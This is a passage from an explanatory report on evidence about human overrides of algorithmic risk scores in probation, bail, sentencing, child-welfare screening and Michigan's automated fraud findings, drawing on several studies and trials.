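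This could bias the results against officers, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains most of them. Police have less choice about whether to make an arrest for serious violence than for drug possession, yet the pattern was much the same for violent arrests as for all arrests. The matched comparison also paired people by race and federal district, which should remove some of the differences in policing, although a district can include both a large city and quiet suburbs.

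### How much accuracy does individual judgment cost?

About half of the federal overrides were policy overrides. Most of these were made under the blanket sex-offence rule, so they are poor evidence about individual review. The other policy grounds are harder to classify, because an officer must judge whether someone is persistently violent or severely mentally ill.

The published AUC figures also cover only people with an override. They are the right figures for judging whether officers made good changes, but they exaggerate the effect of overrides on the system's overall accuracy. In the 2016 counts, the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.57 among people with an override, but only from 0.70 to 0.67 across everyone.

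Cohen and colleagues did not report a figure for the whole caseload in 2020, but we can estimate it roughly if we assume that arrest rates for everyone without an override rose from level to level as they did among the matched people, and then adjust those rates to fit the known total. On that basis, all the overrides together lowered the AUC by about 0.03. The discretionary overrides alone would have lowered it by less than 0.01.

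Huq's argument is about accuracy across the whole population, and the figures for everyone still go in the direction he predicts. But a loss of less than 0.01 is a weak reason to deny officers discretion, particularly if officers without it might manipulate the scores instead, as Cohen and colleagues feared. An agency could have recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing the sex-offence rule, without restricting officers' individual judgment.

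### An experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to randomize which approved overrides take effect. Officers would request overrides and get them approved as usual. A computer would then apply a random half of the approved requests and leave the other people at the risk level the tool assigned. Researchers would follow both groups, along with people who had the same scores but no override request.

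People whose overrides the computer blocked would get the same supervision as people for whom no officer requested an override. If the blocked group had more new arrests, the officers knew something that the tool left out. The difference in new arrests between people with blocked overrides and people with applied overrides would give the effect of the supervision.

The table shows what researchers might find for requests to move people from low to high risk, assuming a 4 percent arrest rate among low-risk people without a request.

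| Explanation | Override blocked | Override applied |
|---|---|---|
| Officers had no extra information and supervision had no effect | 4% | 4% |
| Officers identified riskier people and supervision prevented half of their arrests | 8% | 4% |
| Officers chose safer people and supervision exposed more of their offences | 2% | 4% |

The existing studies observe only the last column, which is the same in all three cases.

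The federal system has enough overrides for such a trial. Researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4 and 8 percent. Officers overrode the levels of 2,558 low-risk people in the 16 months covered by the 2016 study. Detecting a difference between rates of 4 and 5 percent would take about 6,700 people in each group, so a trial could easily miss a small effect.

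Such an experiment would also be hard to run. An officer whose request was blocked might visit the person more often anyway, so the agency might have to pass the case to a colleague who hadn't seen the request. Researchers would also need to record time in custody, technical violations and violent offences separately. And many people would object to blocking an override when an officer fears a serious attack. An agency could exempt those requests, but then the results wouldn't apply to the cases where officers' judgment might matter most. Still, supervision can be randomized, as Philadelphia has done with both low-risk and high-risk people.

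Less intrusive designs can answer part of the question. Georgiou (2014), in *Does increased post-release supervision of criminal offenders reduce recidivism?*, compared people in Washington State who had similar risk characteristics but received different levels of supervision because of their scores. The research organization MDRC used the same approach for pretrial supervision, comparing people just below and just above each cut-off. These comparisons can measure the effect of supervision without blocking any overrides, but only for people near a cut-off. They also can't show whether the people whose scores officers choose to override are riskier than those scores suggest.

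## What happens when judges can depart from a risk score?

Judges who override a risk score are often deciding whether someone waits for trial in jail, so their mistakes do more harm than a probation officer's. The evidence conflicts on whether judges decide better than the algorithm. In one large American city, most judges made worse release decisions than the algorithm would have made at the same release rate. In Dane County, Wisconsin, following the algorithm without a judge would have led to more needless cash bail with no clear benefit.

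### Why a judge's mistakes are hard to count

Most people in the probation studies were living in the community, so researchers could see who was arrested again. But when a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for the people a judge selected for release.

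Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, and 12 of the 80 (15 percent) miss a court date or are arrested again. A tool would also have released 80, but only 70 of them are the same people. Nine of those 70 missed a court date or were arrested again. The judge jailed the other ten, so we don't know how many of them would have done the same. The tool's rate could be anywhere from 11 percent (if none of the ten would have) to 24 percent (if all of them would have), so the tool could be better or worse than the judge.

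The judge may have jailed the ten because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, so they might not have behaved like released people with the same scores. Assuming that they would have rules out the skill the researchers are trying to measure, which is the judge's ability to spot risks that the score misses.

With real data, the uncertainty can be very large. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 judges with an algorithm under the two extreme assumptions that none or all of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on the assumption.

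### Three ways round the problem

One solution is to study courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that judges see similar defendants but some release more of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 10 percent of those releases, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 12 percent. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100 percent suggests a misconduct rate of 14 percent if the whole group were released. This works best when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, because the line then doesn't have to extend far.

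In a randomised trial, a judge can see the score in some cases but not in others. Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but they can measure how seeing the score changes the number of errors. Because cases are assigned at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave if released. If the judge releases three fewer of these people per 100 cases when she sees the score, she makes three more needless decisions against release.

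The third approach is to calculate bounds, the best and worst results possible given the missing outcomes. The bounds are narrow when the judge and the tool mostly agree. Sometimes the tool performs worse than the judge even in its best case.

A second difficulty is that a judge may not be trying to predict misconduct at all, and none of these methods deals with this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call it the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges. A sentence, for instance, may reflect what the judge thinks someone deserves. Bail is easier to study because the law usually limits judges to considering the risk of missed court dates or new crimes.

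### New York

The best-known study of bail decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on New York cases and used differences between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they found that releasing people starting with those at lowest predicted risk could have cut misconduct (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more misconduct.

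The study also found that judges were too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general approach without the inconsistency.

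These results come from simulations of an algorithm that no court was using. Like most of the research that followed Meehl, they compare a model with judges working without it, so they don't show how judges perform when they can see a score and override it.

Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than relying on judges alone. Replacing all the judges' decisions with the algorithm's gave ambiguous results that depended on the weight given to each kind of error.

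### A city where most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have a score. The details here come from their 2023 working paper, and the version since published in the Review of Economic Studies has the same main results. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a tool rated defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of failing to appear in court and, separately, on their risk of being arrested again before the case ended. The tool recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, which was about 16 percent of cases. In the rest, it recommended release, sometimes with conditions such as regular check-ins.

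The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. So a little under half of the overrides were lenient, whereas federal probation officers almost never lowered a risk level.

A judge might override the tool because she prefers to release more people or because she disagrees about who is risky. To test only her judgment about risk, Angelova and colleagues held her release rate fixed. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those released with what it would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. They estimated the hypothetical rate by extending the line across judges, as in the example above, and repeated the estimate for many cutoffs.

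A judge who only wants a higher release rate scores the same as the algorithm on this test. To beat it, she must detain someone else for each person she releases against the ranking, and the person she detains must be the riskier of the two.

With the judges' overrides, misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. Since the court released 83 percent of defendants, that is roughly 750 extra cases. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

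The result doesn't seem to depend on how the police behave, a concern with the probation studies, since it was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. It was also similar when they counted only violent crime or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. It does depend on the extrapolation to full release, although several versions of it gave similar answers.

This is the best evidence for Huq's argument, because the overrides came from officials who had seen the tool's output, the comparison accounts for selective labels, and the average loss isn't trivial. But a rule that bound every judge to the score would prevent the good overrides made by the minority who beat the algorithm, along with the bad ones.

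### What set the better judges apart

The two groups of judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. A limit on how often officials can override, which some developers of probation tools have suggested, would therefore have restrained the better judges as much as the worse ones.

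The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information the tool left out. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions from the facts the tool used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as the New York judges had.

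The researchers could see much of this extra information because the judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report included the defendant's address, the details of the charges and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted, such as a threat to a victim. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. They also gave too little weight to the aggravating factors, which predict it better.

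Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that after these judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges' rates barely changed.

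The weaker judges also set money bail more often, which made release depend partly on whether the defendant could pay. This can keep a poor low-risk person in jail while a richer high-risk one leaves. The better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling instead. In a survey, they said they paid attention to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race.

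Substance abuse and mental health were also the reasons federal probation officers gave most often for discretionary overrides, and those overrides didn't improve prediction. So an override isn't accurate just because it concerns substance abuse or mental health. Only some defendants with untreated psychosis are a greater risk than their scores suggest, and a judge who learns of the condition could respond by detaining the defendant or by arranging treatment.

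It would be hard to turn these findings into a rule that lets only good judges override. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably. A court with fewer cases per judge would have even more trouble. They also acknowledge that their evidence about why the groups differed is only suggestive.

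Making judges more accountable to the public may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people. Their decisions soon went back to normal, and misconduct hardly changed.

### The trial in Dane County

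In Dane County, researchers randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool based on age and criminal history. The PSA rates a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula combines these ratings to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go home without paying a deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this study as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

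*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. The researchers analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 percent of the trial's total, and they call the results an illustration of their method, not the trial's final analysis. The table shows how often the judge and the recommendation agreed.

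| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it in 76 percent of cases instead of 70 percent. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. When the judge's decision differed from the recommendation, it was usually more lenient.

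The score did not significantly change the number of wrong decisions. That fits with the small change in behaviour, but it doesn't prove the score is useless. With about 945 cases in each group and error rates near 15 percent, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the 2.4-point gap in the mid-Atlantic city.

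### Did the score alone beat the judge?

No group in the trial received decisions from the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used bounds. Rough bounds can be calculated from the table with some arithmetic.

As with overrides, only the disagreements between the judge and the score matter. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, she released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail and set cash bail for 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Researchers know what the first group did after release, but not what the second group would have done on a signature bond.

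New violent crime occurred in 5 percent of cases in the trial. If the same rate applies to the 195, cash bail would have been right for about 10 of them and needless for 185. The most favorable assumption for the score is that none of the 89 would have been violent. Even then, the judge made about 99 errors in these cases (10 missed crimes and 89 needless bails), fewer than the 185 or so that following the score would have led to.

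By the same arithmetic, the score could have made fewer errors than the judge only if more than 27 percent of the 195 people had the outcome being predicted. Across the trial, 18 percent of people missed court and 25 percent had a new arrest of any kind, and the rates were probably higher among people the tool classified as risky. So this calculation can't show whether the score or the judge was more accurate for those two outcomes.

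The formal analysis, which uses more information about each case, gives similar results. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail, whichever outcome the researchers used. It would also have produced significantly more total errors when the outcome was violent crime. The article's introduction makes the same claim about missed court dates, but the detailed results support it only if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date.

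For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable to the score alone when a needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a missed crime (*w* below about 2.9). Many people would say that a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as a needless bail, and at those weights the data don't show which is better. But the researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the score alone was never clearly better.

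Testing the recommendation against one outcome at a time also creates a problem. The formula may recommend cash bail because a man has missed several court dates. If he commits no violence, an analysis of violent crime counts the bail as an error, even if he misses court again. When violence is as rare as 5 percent, nearly every cash bail is a mistake by that standard, so whoever sets bail more often will look worse. The mid-Atlantic study avoids this by counting either kind of misconduct in its main results.

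Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which a judge should follow the score. Using new crime as the outcome, they found such cases only among people with fairly high ratings on every risk. Following the score there would have cut the error rate by just 0.4 percentage points on the most cautious assumptions. They then tried replacing the PSA with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and gave it the same facts about each defendant. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge, though this is weak evidence about newer models.

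### When the law tells judges to use a score

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose a little.

The recommendation attached to a risk score may matter as much as the prediction. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges feel safer releasing someone when they can point to a recommendation if things go wrong. If so, judges decide whether to override a recommendation partly based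 on the blame they might face.

Judges didn't extend this leniency equally. In an earlier draft, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in treatment between black and white defendants with identical scores. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) attributes a similar result in Kentucky to judges ignoring lenient recommendations more often for black defendants.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing to help judges find low-risk people who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score but also systematically departed from it. They went against 57 percent of the recommendations to divert someone from prison or jail, and 27 percent of the recommendations not to. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

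Young defendants benefited from the departures, because following the tool strictly would have lengthened their sentences, according to Pruss. Youth predicts reoffending, so risk tools tend to give young people higher scores. In the Pennsylvania sentencing tool that Pruss studied, being under 21 adds 5 points to a score that runs from 0 to 18, while being over 49 adds none. A judge may instead treat youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less mature and has more time to change.

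Virginia judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated sentencing as if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The judges' discretion helped one group that the score would have penalised, but it also meant that some low-risk people did not get the alternative sentence the legislature had wanted for them.

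Sometimes judges ignore the tool. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where judges called the new sentencing tool "useless" and "a non-thing". After years of public opposition, its designers had reduced the output to a small box that either suggested getting additional information or didn't. The state's sentencing commission also found no effect on sentences. This case shows that a legal duty to consult a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. It isn't evidence about the quality of human review, because a judge who never looks at a score can't improve or worsen its accuracy.

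A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk tools, by Viljoen and colleagues, found modest falls in both incarceration and reoffending. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Why the results differ

The two main bail studies disagree less than they seem to, because they address different questions. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and judges released 83 percent, so they differed over whom to release. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the judge set it in about 25 percent, so they also differed over how many people should have to pay. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in overall rates by comparing everyone at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues included them.

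The PSA might therefore rank defendants better than the Dane County judge and still make more errors, because the county's formula recommends cash bail too readily. Until the county changes the formula, judges can protect people from a cutoff that is too strict by departing from the recommendation. The test in the mid-Atlantic city doesn't count that kind of correction in judges' favor, so its results don't measure the total effect of their discretion.

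Tool quality probably explains less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which leaves much room for improvement. But Angelova and colleagues found that the city's simple points system predicted misconduct almost as well as the more sophisticated kind of model in the New York study. The city had developed its tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times, which may have helped.

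The information judges have may matter more. The mid-Atlantic hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, by video, with almost no prosecutors present and little input from public defenders. The judges had few chances to discover what Meehl called a broken leg, a rare fact that should override the prediction. Longer hearings might have improved their overrides, but they would also have given weaker judges more irrelevant details to react to. Federal probation officers know far more about the people they supervise, yet most of their overrides were no better.

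Another possibility is that the Dane County trial happened to involve an unusually good judge, like the one in ten who beat the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe comparing the same judge with and without the score. If one person, or very few, made most of the decisions, the trial measured their skill rather than that of judges in general.

Finally, judges have different aims in different decisions. The mid-Atlantic judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to criticise them for releasing the wrong people by that measure. A Virginia judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think that he deserves less punishment. More reoffending would be a bad result of that decision, but it would not show that she had misjudged the risk.

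## When does human review catch the algorithm's mistakes, and how should it be designed?

The probation officers and judges in the earlier studies were mostly overriding tools that worked as intended. Reviewers can be more useful when the software is faulty, as it was at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and at Michigan's unemployment agency.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores, from 1 to 20, the risk that the county will place a child outside the home and the risk that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case "mandatory", and the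 worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

A glitch made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, so it could miss part of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports in which the worker was free to decide, and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low.

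The workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and to about 30 percent of the others. If they had simply followed the screen, cases with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the score was correct. After visiting, investigators opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

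Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent investigators to 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, and 71 percent of cases that should have had the label. If that last rate also held for correctly labelled cases, workers rejected 43 percent of the wrong labels and 29 percent of the right ones. Under the break-even rule, a reviewer who is 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one reduces errors only if at least 40 percent of the labels are wrong, and the published rates imply that roughly a third were.

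That calculation is rough, and it counts a label as right whenever the tool would have produced it from correct data. But a worker can have good reason to close such a case, for instance if the caller described nothing that the law counts as abuse. Still, it shows that reviewers can catch many errors without reducing the total number of errors.

The call workers did well with low scores, while the federal probation officers were poor at finding people the tool had rated too low. But the officers had to guess which few of the low-risk people would be arrested again, whereas the call workers could open the county's records and find history the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. Newer staff, who have always had a score, might check the records less.

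De-Arteaga and colleagues mention similar behaviour among judges in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated some sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. So reviewers may catch errors in only one direction.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of unemployment fraud. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision by the federal district court in eastern Michigan, the software looked for discrepancies between employers' wage records and people's benefit claims, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. The software had no means of determining intent, but anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a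 finding of intentional fraud. So did anyone who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire that the system had posted to her online account. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

Published error rates range from 44 to 93 percent because they cover different cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final official count. The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed 85 percent of those the computer had made alone and 44 percent of those that had also gone to an investigator. The Associated Press (2017) reported the combined rate as 70 percent. The often-quoted 93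 percent comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed only 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups, final count | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency said that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. Those findings were still serious errors, because the penalty was for fraud.

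Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and human involvement may not explain why one group's error rate was half the other's. It is also unclear how much the humans did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes these cases as involving staff and contact with the claimant, but the court found that staff could decide cases by following the same "logic trees" as the software. A staff member opened three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, and the system's log marked the decisions as automatic. The last steps took several seconds, outside business hours, yet an agency witness attributed the decisions to an examiner.

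Some errors came from rules that the staff and the computer both followed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a quarter, so a person who worked for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have been earning while claiming benefits. A reviewer who follows the same rule will reach the same wrong answer. In another 15 percent of the reversals, staff corrected the finding after reaching the claimant and learning something new, which is closer to what people usually hope for from human review.

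Even a very poor reviewer would have reduced the errors in the computer-only cases. Throwing out 30 percent of those 40,195 findings at random would have cleared about 10,250 people who were wrongly accused and about 1,810 who were rightly accused, for a net reduction of about 8,440 errors. Throwing out the same share of the investigator findings would have added about 800 errors, because more than half of those findings were correct.

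But the random reviewer would also have left 70 percent of the false accusations in place. When a tool is wrong this often, the obvious remedy is to stop using it, and Michigan ended the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The right to appeal had done little to limit the damage. People had appealed only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, and many of the accused learned of the accusation only after the deadline.

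### People and algorithms in experiments

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that the value of review depends on the quality of the tool. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of these human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

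The results are in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

That average conceals a sharp split. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks:

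| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding a person raised the AI's errors from 27 to 31 per 100 for hotel reviews but cut them from 27 to 10 for birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A weaker forecaster can still be a useful reviewer if she changes few answers, but in these experiments people who were weaker at the task usually changed too many answers or the wrong ones.

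An update found much the same for generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and people checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each step. The update also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little direct evidence about probation scores, but it gives some assurance that the earlier result wasn't peculiar to older AI.

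Lay people's forecasts of reoffending fit the same pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. Access to the algorithm reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, although its effects on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

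These experiments are useful because researchers can compare the person, the algorithm and the two together on the same cases. However, participants in an online experiment don't meet a real defendant, and a probation officer may know things that the experiment leaves out. The results are therefore better evidence about how people combine a score with the facts they are given than about whether officials can discover new facts.

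### Following the tool when it is wrong

A reviewer may also miss an error because she trusts the tool too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when available information shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a problem because no warning light came on, and errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering an invasive test because the software wrongly recommended it.

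The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. In some experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy for more control over an algorithm's output. In terms of the break-even rule, automation bias makes reviewers change too few wrong decisions, and aversion makes them change too many right ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects whether people show automation bias or aversion. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where someone could in principle check the answer now, such as whether a machine has a fault. Aversion appears more in forecasting, where every method makes visible mistakes. If that is right, a reviewer of Michigan's fraud findings was more at risk of approving everything, and a judge predicting missed court dates of overriding too often. This is only a tendency,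 though, since judges in some courts simply follow the score and others ignore it.

In the Allegheny study, the workers neither completely disregarded the tool nor always followed it. After they began using it, they investigated more of the cases it rated as high risk, but they also rejected a third of the mandatory labels.

### A trial with working officials

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county of a similar tool that had no glitch. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random half of the households, they could look up a score predicting whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was calculated from past records and did not use the current allegation. Workers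 could ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

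The teams seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past and spent more of the discussion on what had changed. Their notes mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events more often. They did not simply move investigations to the children with the highest scores, which makes sense, since a caller could make a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child with no history or report something trivial about a child with a long one.

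The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom workers investigated but whose scores fell below that cutoff would have been no worse off without an investigation. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the score still did slightly better than the score alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

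Forcing the teams to follow the highest scores would probably have added little. Among uninvestigated children who scored 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they did. Teams that saw the score had already found most of the children such a rule would have caught.

The Colorado results are good evidence that officials with free discretion can make valuable use of a score, but weaker evidence that they outperform the score alone. The researchers also left out 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that did not consult the tool. They acknowledge that group decisions may have contributed to the success, so an officer reading a file alone might do worse.

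### Conditions that favour review

The best reason to involve a person is that she has information the tool lacks. In Colorado, that information was the allegation itself, and in Allegheny County it was the call and the correct records. Federal probation officers, by contrast, often overrode the PCRA because of things it already measured. The information also has to predict the outcome, and the weaker bail judges went wrong by relying on out-of-state addresses, which did not.

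The case for human review is also stronger when the tool is weak or faulty, as both Michigan and the meta-analysis suggest. But reviewers usually can't tell how reliable a tool is from the scores alone, so the agency has to measure its accuracy first and tell them the result. Otherwise they may defer to a poor tool or override a good one on a hunch.

Feedback should help people learn which of their overrides were mistakes, although the evidence for this is thin. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, but that feedback was about the algorithm's errors rather than their own. In the self-injury trial, experience alone did not detectably help the therapists.

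Officers can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. If an officer moves a man from low to high risk and he has no new arrest, she may conclude that her extra visits prevented one. He probably would have had no new arrest at low risk either, because few low-risk people have one. Useful feedback would show her what happened to similar people who stayed at low risk.

Reviewers need time to find anything new. Research on automation bias has linked time pressure and complex tasks to excessive reliance on a tool. In Colorado, nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, including the quarter of cases that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. This suggests that agencies should focus reviewers' time on difficult cases. It doesn't show that longer discussion would improve decisions in easy ones, because the cases that benefited were harder to begin with.

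### Designing the override

Some of the agencies in these studies already required written reasons or a second approval, but none of the studies randomly assigned officials to work with or without those rules. The studies provide only indirect evidence on caps, downward-only overrides and tracking of reviewers.

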